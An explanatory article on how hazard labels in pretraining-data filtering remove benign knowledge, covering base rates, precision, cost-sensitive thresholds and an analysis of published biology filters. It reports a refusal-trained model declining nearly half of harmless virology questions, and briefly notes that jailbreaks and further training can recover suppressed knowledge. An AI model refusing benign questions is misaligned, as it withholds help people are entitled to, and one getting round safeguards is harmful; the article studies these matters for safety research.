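# Loss of benign knowledge when hazard labels are too broad

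## How hazard labels come to remove benign knowledge

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous collection of text called the corpus. The model learns virology by the same procedure as French grammar and contract law, in whatever proportions the corpus contains them. A shorter phase afterwards, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

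Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts can help or harm. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives examples from biology and computer security. A researcher needs virology to create a vaccine, and a malicious actor could use the same virology to design a pathogen. An engineer who understands how software breaks can patch a hole that an intruder would exploit. The same is true in chemistry, where anyone trying to rescue an old antibiotic from bacterial resistance has to know how to alter a molecule's side chains, and skill in synthesis also helps a person who wants to make a poison.

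Developers usually guard against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that screen prompts and answers. These defences act on behaviour and leave the knowledge inside the network, where a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the safeguards) may still reach it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Those models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times as many as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Results like this are why some developers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models entirely, which requires someone to decide which text contains it.

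A hazard label marks a document, a passage or a single token as carrying knowledge the developer wants the model to lack. Pretraining corpora are too large to label by hand (the one used by O'Brien and colleagues held about 410 million documents), so software applies the labels. The software may use a list of suspicious keywords or a classifier, which is a small model that scores each piece of text. The developer picks a threshold and treats everything that scores above it as hazardous.

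### What developers do with a label

The bluntest use is document filtering: the developer deletes every labelled document before pretraining begins, and the model never sees any of it.

Token filtering keeps the document and acts on individual tokens within it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. With loss masking, the model still processes the labelled tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also excludes these tokens from the loss, and replaces each one with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked words because they remain in its context.

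Gradient routing trains the model on text labelled hazardous but directs the resulting changes mostly into a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when labels are unreliable, because what the model learns from hazardous text the labeller missed tends to end up in the same part.

Unlearning instead trains a finished model further so that it loses chosen knowledge. This takes little compute compared with a new pretraining run, but the removal is fragile. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that further training on a few examples can quickly bring the knowledge back.

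An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model and can attach or remove. In this field, adapters are mostly used to restore knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without any text from four specialist domains, then trained one adapter per domain, so that a vetted virology laboratory could in principle receive the base model with the virology adapter. The knowledge in a mislabelled virology paper would then be missing only for users without that adapter, rather than for everyone, as it would be after document filtering alone.

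### Why harmless text ends up with a label

A false positive is benign text labelled as hazardous, and a false negative is hazardous text without a hazard label. Precision is the share of labelled text that is truly hazardous, recall is the share of truly hazardous text that is labelled, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The base rate is the share of the whole corpus that is truly hazardous. The forget set contains the data or questions on which the developer wants the model to do badly, and the retain set contains those on which it should do as well as before. Collateral loss is any drop in benign capability caused by removing hazardous knowledge.

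Researchers rarely work with real weapons knowledge. They use proxy knowledge that is not itself dangerous. The most common source is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their proxy and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. For the retain set, many studies use MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 school, university and professional subjects.

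Developers worry more about false negatives, the hazardous documents that a label misses, because a model can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray snippets in its English training documents. A few overlooked papers might similarly teach a model hazardous knowledge, so the natural response is to label broadly.

Some false positives are classifier errors. O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of what their filter had removed after both a keyword check and a classifier. The samples included a market report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, the Wikipedia entry for a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises, one of which concerned drought monitoring.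 Two samples per source are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how the errors arise. Most of the classifier's training examples were scientific papers, all in English, so news and translation exercises were unlike most of what it was trained on. The list of 6,178 keywords included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and the name of a routine laboratory enzyme. Single words are poor evidence of a document's topic anyway, because a word like "virus" is used in both virology and computer security.

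The same samples included a worked answer on how to modify amoxicillin so that it works against resistant bacteria. Whether that label was a mistake depends on how broadly developers define the hazardous category, and sometimes they define it broadly on purpose. Shilov and colleagues wanted to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter deleted articles in the biology category, while their strict filter also deleted medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A chemistry article deleted by the strict filter is a false positive, because the target was biology, even if the classifier correctly labelled it as chemistry. The classifier's accuracy scores therefore won't reveal this kind of over-labelling. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect, and O'Brien and colleagues state that they preferred to over-filter.

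Some documents mix text that a filter should remove with text that it should keep. Rathi and Radford's classifier was trained partly on a document about growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. With a single label for the whole document, a filter must either remove the horticulture or keep the mentions of pathogens. Even specialist papers are mixed. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored the sentences of the WMDP biology forget corpus, a collection of papers that experts had selected as hazardous. Only 40.5% of the corpus reached their hazard threshold, though this figure is rough because the score relies on a crude contrast between two sets of keywords. A document filter would have removed the other 59.5% as well.

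### From a wrong label to a lost capability

Labeling benign text as hazardous leads to a loss of benign knowledge only if the model then fails to learn from that text (or, under gradient routing, learns from it in a part that the developer deletes) and the rest of the corpus does not teach the same thing. Unlearning differs in the first condition, because it suppresses something the model has already learned.

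Removing benign documents often fails to remove the knowledge in them, because training text is redundant. Thousands of documents explain how vaccines work, and a model that misses a tenth of them can learn it from the others. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, many of which they say were harmless, and the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 56.05% to 55.53%. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of removing those documents, which was small for common knowledge.

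Language models tend to answer questions less accurately when fewer training documents contain the relevant facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each of thousands of trivia questions, the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. If the same trend held, losing a tenth of the documents on a subject would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point, and losing nine tenths would lower it by about ten.

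These are correlations, so the team also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus in all, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model could not answer those either.

Over-labelling can do real damage when knowledge is rare. Suppose *k* documents teach a fact and a filter wrongly removes each of them with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the fact disappears completely with probability *p^k*. When *p* is 10%, that probability is one in 100,000 for a fact taught by five documents, but one in ten for a fact taught by only one. Facts that occur exactly once are common enough that *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives them a name, monofacts.

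Assuming independence is also too optimistic. Documents on one narrow subject share vocabulary, so a keyword that catches one of them will probably catch others. In the extreme case the filter removes all five or none, and the chance of total loss is back to one in ten. Specialist fields close to the hazardous ones are the most exposed, because they use the suspicious words and have few documents. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such niche expertise among the things models already learn poorly. Adding text from elsewhere may not help much, because Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts were rare in all five corpora they compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, even though different teams had collected them separately.

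One might object that a model cannot lose what it never had, and the retraining experiment supports that for the models of 2022. It is a weaker defence now. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, they fitted the formula

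quality = σ(α · log₁₀ *P* + β · log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how much training text covers it), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fit explains 60% of the variation. An S-shaped curve is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, so thinning out a topic's text should cost little if the model knows the topic thoroughly or hardly at all, and most if the model half knows it. Bigger models move obscure topics up from the flat bottom onto the steep part, where there is something to lose. Nobody deleted any text in this study, though, and the step from comparing topics to predicting the effect of a filter is an inference.

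*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages, and finds that the strongest current models store the obscure facts almost as often as the popular ones but have trouble recalling the obscure ones.

Better labels would not eliminate collateral loss. Hazardous and benign knowledge can depend on the same concepts, and Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method where the overlap is large. Lee and colleagues examined this overlap in a 14-billion-parameter model by projecting its internal activity for each question onto the two directions in which that activity varied most. They found that 43% of the ordinary virology questions from MMLU fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous WMDP questions.

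### Missing knowledge and refusal

A model may fail to answer a harmless virology question because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but refuses to give it. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these cases. Lee and colleagues gave several versions of the same model MMLU's virology questions without answer options. The unmodified model answered 34.3% correctly and refused none. A version trained to refuse hazardous questions answered 21.7% correctly and refused 48.2%, while a version treated with an unlearning method called RMU answered 24.7% correctly and refused none. The two treated models had similar accuracy, even though the first refused nearly half of these harmless questions and the RMU model scored lower than the original only because it gave more wrong answers.

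A developer can correct over-refusal with more post-training because the model still has the knowledge, but missing knowledge has to be supplied through further training, an adapter or the prompt. Supplying it in the prompt can work well. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which suggests that filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to use them.

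Wrong answers and refusals do not always show whether a model lacks knowledge. A model may answer wrongly because it fails to recall a fact it has stored, and it may refuse a question whose answer it never learned. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of models' pretraining text and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The version whose medical tokens they had replaced with placeholders refused about twice as often as a model trained on all the medical text.

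## Choosing a threshold when hazardous text is rare

Wherever the developer sets the threshold, it divides the corpus into four groups. Besides the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), there are true positives (TP), which are hazardous documents with a hazard label, and true negatives (TN), which are benign documents without one. The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

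recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The false-positive rate is the share of all benign text that the filter removes. It is easy to confuse with the share of removed text that is benign, which is one minus precision. When hazardous text is rare, the two can differ greatly.

### Why rarity ruins precision

Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents and 0.5% of them are hazardous. (The 0.5% is invented, but a real base rate for weapons-related text could well be lower.) The classifier has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches 490,000 of the 500,000 hazardous documents, but it also removes 4,975,000 of the 99.5 million benign ones. The filter therefore deletes about 5.5 million documents, and only 9% of them are hazardous.

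The same classifier would look excellent on a test set that was half hazardous. Its precision there would be 95% and its F1 score 0.97, against 0.16 on the corpus. Nothing about the classifier has changed except the mixture of text it reads. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

so precision stays low unless the false-positive rate is about as small as the base rate or smaller. To reach a precision of 50% in this example, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.49%. For 90% it would need 0.055%, or about one mistake in every 1,800 benign documents. Labelled test sets rarely resemble a corpus in this respect. The one that O'Brien and colleagues built for their classifier was 36% hazardous.

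A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so only a better classifier can reduce missed hazardous documents and false positives at the same time. With a given classifier, the developer has to decide how many benign documents are worth losing to catch one more hazardous one.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives decision theory's standard rule for choosing a threshold in any two-way classification. The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that the scores are true probabilities. For example, one in five of the documents that score 0.2 is hazardous.

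Let *p* be the probability that a document is hazardous, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Removing the document is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*) · c_FP. Keeping it is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost of keeping it is *p* · c_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

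(1 − *p*) · c_FP < *p* · c_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.01, and the developer should delete even a document that is 98% likely to be harmless. Only this ratio matters, so the developer doesn't have to quantify how bad either error is on its own. The formula can also be used to infer the ratio from a threshold. A developer who removes everything above a calibrated score *t* is acting as if a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive.

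The probability *p* already accounts for the base rate, so the formula needs no separate term for it. A paragraph about culturing bacteria is less likely to be hazardous in a corpus where hazardous text is rarer, so a calibrated classifier would give it a lower score. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that base rates and costs are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of hazardous examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one.

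A filter's overall precision can mislead a developer who applies this rule. In the example above, 9% of the removed documents were hazardous, but those just over the threshold are the least suspicious, and perhaps only 1% of them are hazardous. The filter is better than no filter if a false negative does more than about ten times as much harm as a false positive. But whether it was worthwhile to remove the million lowest-scoring documents it removed depends on how many of those were hazardous.

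### How published studies set their cutoffs

None of the published filters discussed here has a cutoff based on an explicit weighting of missed hazardous text against wrongly removed benign text. O'Brien and colleagues used their classifier mainly in the annealing stage, a shorter second stage of pretraining on text richer in science and worked questions. They chose a cutoff of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and deliberately did little further tuning.

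In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also set their cutoff by volume. They ranked documents by medical content, their proxy for hazardous knowledge, and deleted from the top until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. This method is practical because it needs no calibration and the developer knows in advance how much text will be left. But the share removed may not match the share that is hazardous. If 0.5% of documents are hazardous and the filter removes 5%, precision cannot exceed 10% even with a perfect ranking.

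In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic evaluated the trained models instead. They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models on text filtered at different thresholds to trade off safety against usefulness. At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell but none of their tests of benign ability showed a significant drop. This method comes closest to measuring what a developer cares about, but it is expensive because every candidate threshold needs its own pretraining run. It can also miss a real loss if the tests are noisy, and the team describe their mathematics results as noisy.

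Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on held-out text, as the fairest balance between precision and recall.

Shilov and colleagues deleted whole topics instead of setting a cutoff on the score. Wikipedia's own software scores every article on 64 topics, and they assigned each article to the topic with the highest score. Their weak filter therefore keeps an article that scores 0.6 for biology if it scores 0.7 for medicine, but deletes one that scores 0.3 for biology if its other scores are lower. No single weighting of the harm of keeping hazardous text against the harm of losing benign text would produce both decisions. Their strict filter deletes the first article, but only by deleting everything else about medicine as well.

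If the scores were calibrated, the two cutoffs would imply opposite judgments about which error is worse. A threshold of 0.0105 would imply that a false negative is about 94 times as bad as a false positive (0.9895/0.0105), and a threshold of 0.939 that a false positive is about 15 times as bad as a false negative (0.939/0.061). It is hard to believe that Anthropic, a company worried about weapons of mass destruction, thinks deleting a harmless web page is 15 times worse than keeping a dangerous one. Some difference between the thresholds could be sensible, because O'Brien and colleagues were designing a safeguard for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor after release, whereas Anthropic serves its models through its own systems and can screen inputs and outputs.

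The more likely explanation is that the scores aren't probabilities. About a third of the documents O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were hazardous, far more than in the text it went on to filter. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate, and the correction is simplest in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). When the base rate changes from *b* to *b′*, the odds change by the factor

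[*b′*/(1 − *b′*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

If 5% of the documents reaching this classifier were hazardous, the factor would be about a tenth, a score of 0.0105 would correspond to a probability of about 0.1%, and the implied cost ratio would rise from 94 to more than 900. But this correction wrongly assumes that hazardous and benign documents each look the same in the corpus as they did in training. The training set consisted largely of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

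The filter's handling of long documents distorts the scores further. The classifier scored each long document in chunks, and the filter deleted the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. If a benign book fills ten chunks and each has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the book has nearly a 10% chance of deletion.

Classifiers can also be overconfident. Elkan notes that one common type, naive Bayes, usually ranks examples correctly but pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If the classifier of Chen and colleagues behaved similarly, a score of 0.939 might correspond to a true probability of 0.3, and the threshold would instead imply that a false negative is 2.3 times as bad as a false positive. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers only on synthetic documents, so we can't tell from their F1 scores what probability 0.939 corresponds to on real web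 text. The ratios of 94 and 15 therefore illustrate the formula but are weak evidence of what either team valued.

A developer can find a good cutoff even if a classifier's scores are poorly calibrated. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score which puts documents in the right order can reach the best possible F1 with a suitable threshold. Ling and Sheng describe a similar method for weighted errors, which tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total. Calibration matters for knowing how a cutoff trades false positives against false negatives. A developer could estimate this by having experts label a random sample of documents that score just above the cutoff. If 10% were hazardous, the cutoff would be treating a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive. At very low probabilities this takes a lot of labelling, since a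 sample of 200 documents would contain only about two hazardous ones if the true rate were 1%.

### What maximising F1 says about costs

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives, even if the developer never chooses one, and that weight depends on how good the classifier is.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of documents removed plus the number of hazardous documents in the corpus. Removing one more document, with probability *s* of being hazardous, adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *s* exceeds half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general result that, with calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, this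 threshold is never above 0.5.

Putting that threshold into the cost formula gives a ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost of (2 − F1)/F1. If a classifier's best F1 is 0.9, maximising F1 weights a false negative 1.2 times as heavily as a false positive. The ratio rises to 3 if the best F1 is 0.5, and to 19 if it is 0.1. A developer who maximises F1 with a worse classifier therefore acts as if hazardous documents were more dangerous, although the documents are the same. The cost rule would keep the same threshold for both classifiers.

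In the extreme case, a classifier can't tell hazardous text from benign text and gives every document the same score. Lipton and colleagues show that labelling every document hazardous then gives the best F1. If 0.5% of documents are hazardous, each document scores 0.005, and deleting the entire corpus earns an F1 of about 0.00995. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half of that, slightly below 0.005, so every document is deleted. A rule that treats both kinds of error as equally bad would delete nothing, because its threshold is 0.5.

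Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also makes a document's label depend on the other documents in the collection. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a document with a 10% chance of being positive gets the label if it has the highest probability in its collection. In a large collection where every other document has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about two thirds and the threshold is about one third, so the same document does not get the label. Adding a new source of text to a corpus could therefore change the best threshold for the old text.

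The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Deleting 500,000 benign documents therefore lowers F1 by the same amount whether they come from a field with 600,000 documents or one with 60 million, even though it removes most of the smaller field and less than 1% of the larger one, where the loss would be hard to detect.

Rathi and Radford's filters had best F1 scores of about 0.9, which implies a ratio between 1.1 and 1.2. That is reasonable in their experiment, where the "hazardous" knowledge is ordinary medicine and a missed document harms nobody. It would be a strange ratio for text about pathogens, because a developer who copied the method would be giving a missed bioweapon protocol about the same weight as a wrongly removed gardening article.

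### When documents do not have separate costs

The cost rule also has a weakness, which is that it assumes each error adds a fixed amount to the total cost, whatever happens to the rest of the corpus.

A filter could easily fix part of this problem by using a higher threshold in subjects with few documents, where each false positive removes more of what the model could learn. The filters described above apply the same threshold to common and rare subjects. Elkan points out that an error may do more harm on one example than on another. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, it loses the amount of the payment, so the bank should be more suspicious of large payments.

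Redundant training text makes it harder to defend the assumption that the knowledge lost by deleting each document adds up. When a thousand documents teach the same thing, deleting the first loses almost nothing and deleting the last loses whatever they all taught, so assigning each document the average loss would be too high for the first and too low for the last.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured a curve of this kind. They trained models on records of chess games, in which about 7% of positions require the player to get out of check. Every move stayed in the text, but the models trained on only a fraction *f* of the replies to check. Compared with a model trained on all the replies, at the same level of skill on everything else, the odds that a model preferred a legal reply changed by the factor

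(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

where τ is what the rest of the games taught about escaping check, measured in units of what the replies themselves added. In weaker models τ was about 0.15, and in the best ones it was about 0.015.

Suppose the fully trained model gives legal replies a 90% probability in some position. With τ at 0.15, losing a tenth of the examples lowers that probability to 89%, losing nine tenths lowers it to 66%, and losing all of them lowers it to 54%. Losing the last tenth therefore lowers it by 12 percentage points, compared with less than one for the first tenth. The decline is even steeper with τ at 0.015, where the probability is 89% after losing a tenth of the examples, 50% after losing nine tenths, and 12% with none left.

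For a benign subject that a filter thins by mistake, this means that the early losses do much less harm than the late ones. For hazardous knowledge, it means that a false negative does the most harm when there are few others. A filter with perfect recall leaves the model at 12%. Missing 1% of the hazardous examples raises that to 18%, whereas a filter that already misses half of them adds only about 0.3 points by missing another 1%.

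The formula predicted results well, without any fitted constants, for chess and for knowledge of capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. Marosi and Antal had to fit constants to the data for strings of nested brackets, a notation for molecules and the board game Othello. Nobody has tested the formula on a benign field that a hazard filter thinned by accident, so applying it there is an extrapolation. Its general shape is still plausible, and it agrees with what Shilov and colleagues saw when they filtered Spanish out of a bilingual model's training data. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories slipped through.

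This shape is a problem for any method that judges documents one at a time. A developer with a mediocre filter may find that catching a few more hazardous documents has almost no effect and conclude that filtering is pointless, even though catching nearly all of them would have a large effect. Developers who can afford it can avoid the problem by training a model on each filter's output and comparing the results, as Chen and colleagues did. The cost rule is still useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold when circumstances change.

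### Recall or precision

The best argument for high recall is that a model may learn much of what the filter was supposed to keep out from just a few missed documents. This argument probably gets stronger with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in a corpus. In those experiments, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, developers should count missed documents instead of quoting a percentage. A recall of 98% leaves 10,000 hazardous documents in the example corpus and 100,000 in one ten times as large. Leaving only 1,000 would require recall of 99.8% in the smaller corpus and 99.98% in the larger.

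Rathi and Radford add that large models can tolerate the false positives. A very low threshold removes nearly all the hazardous text and much of the related benign text, but a sufficiently large model learns enough from the benign text that remains. They concede that more aggressive filters made their models worse in all areas. The argument also depends on some benign text remaining, which is likely for general biology but not for small specialities close to the hazardous field.

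Removing too much knowledge is also an easier error to undo than removing too little, because a developer can add missing knowledge later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

The case for precision starts from the base rate. The 5% false-positive rate in the example is an average over the whole corpus, including recipes and football reports that no biology filter would flag, so it understates the loss in biology and medicine. Suppose that 10 million of the documents are about those fields and that they account for nine tenths of the false positives. The filter then removes about 45% of the benign text in those fields. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did its main damage in chemistry and biology.

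High recall may also protect less than it appears to, because models can learn part of the skill from the rest of the corpus. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a game they had not seen, these models ranked the move played above the other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on everything. They still assigned a lot of probability to illegal moves, so the skill was incomplete. But when Marosi and Antal trained other models on the replies to check that had been withheld from them, those models reached the target level with less than 1% of the training text a new model would have needed (3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up phase that contained none of the withheld replies).

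The last percentage point of a filter's recall may not delay an attacker for long if they can download the model and have a collection of relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of hostile training, which is a serious obstacle for an amateur but only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens originally used to train the models. A missed document still matters when the attacker lacks the papers or the skill to train a model.

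Other safeguards also weaken the case for high recall, at least for models that stay on the developer's own servers. Refusal training and screening can catch some of what a false negative lets in, but no comparable safeguard restores the immunology that a false positive removed. Open-weight models depend more on the filter, so a lower threshold makes sense for them.

A two-stage filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues can ease the conflict, because the classifier restores benign documents that the keywords flagged. But it can't remove hazardous documents that the keywords missed, so it never improves recall. If the keywords flag 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier also flags 95% of those, the full filter catches about 93%.

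The right threshold also depends on what happens to labelled text. With token filtering, a false positive removes a few words instead of a whole article, which justifies a lower threshold. Gradient routing is more robust to missed hazardous text, so it allows a higher one.

Glarou and Jaggi's method makes false positives more harmful. Besides deleting medical documents, they periodically trained their models to predict some of the deleted text badly, which they call suppression. Suppressing a benign document does more harm than only deleting it, because the model trains against its content. They used two cutoffs on the same ranking, deleting the top 20% of tokens but drawing the text for suppression only from the top 5%. They did not test whether 5% was the best choice, but under the cost rule, the more harmful use should have a stricter cutoff.

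## Tests of classifiers on labelled documents

A developer can measure a filter's errors before training a model by running the filter on documents whose correct labels are known. The most detailed published results of this kind are for the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues.

### A keyword list built from papers

The team started with two collections of biology papers that come with WMDP, one of 24,453 papers containing the proxy knowledge they wanted to remove and one of 66,360 papers on general biology. They gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B each of the 15,231 hazardous papers in their training set and asked it to extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.

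A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the two collections were in hazardous papers, and 6,178 terms passed. This minimum is lenient because it admits terms with up to 60% of their occurrences in general biology papers. General papers outnumbered hazardous ones by roughly four to one, so a term at the minimum was only two to three times as common in a hazardous paper as in a general one. If 1% of web pages were hazardous and the term were also two to three times as common on those pages as on others, a page containing it would have a 2% to 3% chance of being hazardous.

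Some of the terms refer to dangerous subjects, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others are broad, such as "bioinformatics", or name everyday laboratory supplies, such as "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that copies DNA in routine tests, and "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium", a nutrient solution for growing animal cells. The filter acts only on documents that contain at least two listed terms, so it leaves alone text that mentions just one in passing. A paper on muscle growth could still contain two in its list of materials.

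The single-stage version deletes any document with at least two terms. The two-stage version sends such documents to a classifier, ModernBERT, and deletes them only if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, including the WMDP papers, articles, lectures and exams that a smaller Llama model had written from those papers, and about 60,000 web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled. Fewer than one document in ten reaches the second stage, so building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model.

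### Error rates on the test documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on two sets of documents. The first contains only WMDP documents and their rewritten versions, and the second also includes web pages labelled by Llama. The false-positive rates in the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | WMDP documents only | With web pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
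| Benign documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| False-positive rate | about 53% | about 69% |

In the larger set, a recall of 98.21% means that the list flagged about 10,600 hazardous documents. These were 44.02% of all the documents it flagged, so the total was about 24,100. The other 13,500 or so were benign, which is 69% of the 19,521 benign documents in the set.

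The team collected web pages for labelling only from those the keyword list had already flagged, so all 6,637 benign web pages in the test set were certain to count as false positives. The rise from 53% to 69% therefore doesn't show that the list does worse on web pages. The 53% figure is more informative because it comes from documents that weren't selected with the keyword list. These were mostly general biology papers and rewrites of them, with some material on computer security, economics, law, physics and chemistry.

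This way of collecting web pages also hides false negatives. The test contains no web page that the keywords missed, so the 98% recall describes scientific papers and rewrites of them. Three quarters of the hazardous WMDP documents were rewrites, and the instructions for turning a paper into a lecture required the model to keep all the technical terminology. A real lecture or forum post that explained the same procedure in plainer words would be harder to catch.

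### Error rates on web text

The 69% figure cannot apply to the whole corpus, because the keyword list flagged only 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Llama's labels allow a better estimate. It classified 11.4% of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as hazardous. If those pages were typical and Llama's labels were correct, the list wrongly flagged about 7.5% of all benign web pages, and its precision on web text was about 11%.

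The test set overstated the false-positive rate about ninefold because most of its benign documents were about biology, while most web pages contain no biological terms. It also overstated precision about fourfold because 36% of its documents were hazardous, compared with perhaps 1% of web pages.

The classifier removes most of these false positives if its threshold is high. When O'Brien and colleagues required a classifier score above 0.5 as well as two keywords, the filter deleted 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone. It kept about 89% of the documents flagged by keywords, or some 31 million. In the annealing data, which contained many more scientific papers, the same rule deleted 2.02% of documents instead of 9.36%, keeping 78% of those flagged. With a much lower cutoff of 0.0105, it deleted 4.96% and kept only 47% of those flagged.

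The classifier and Llama each judged 89% of the pages flagged by the keyword list to be benign. Because the classifier learned from Llama's labels, this agreement shows that it learned to reproduce Llama's judgments. It is not independent evidence that 89% of the list's deletions were mistakes.

### What the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision or recall on the corpus itself, because so much text is difficult to label. In an appendix, they describe what the filter removed from the annealing data and print twelve randomly chosen documents, two from each of six sources. These documents include the oil-market report and the amoxicillin answer.

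Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. The printed examples are a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. The filter also removed a web report on how immune cells attack transplanted lungs in mice and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. Discussion of the COVID-19 pandemic, including its social and economic effects, was a common source of errors on the web and in Wikipedia.

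The filter did worst on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The team think most of what it removed from there was harmless, even though the classifier overruled the keyword list more often there than anywhere else. One of the two examples is a question about how to recognise when a sequencing machine has recorded two cells as one. In a collection of model-written science questions, however, most of the removed documents they saw contained biology related to their target.

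None of the twelve documents explains how to make, strengthen or spread a pathogen, though the hepatitis study is arguably close enough to count as proxy knowledge. The team concludes that its false-positive rates are probably high.

Models trained on the filtered text did badly on WMDP's biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that recall was good. That is reasonable evidence, and it avoids the problems with the test set. Precision is harder to infer this way. In a blog post about the work, they say they were surprised by how little scores fell on most benchmarks, and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But steady scores on general benchmarks don't show that there were few false positives, or that specialised knowledge survived.

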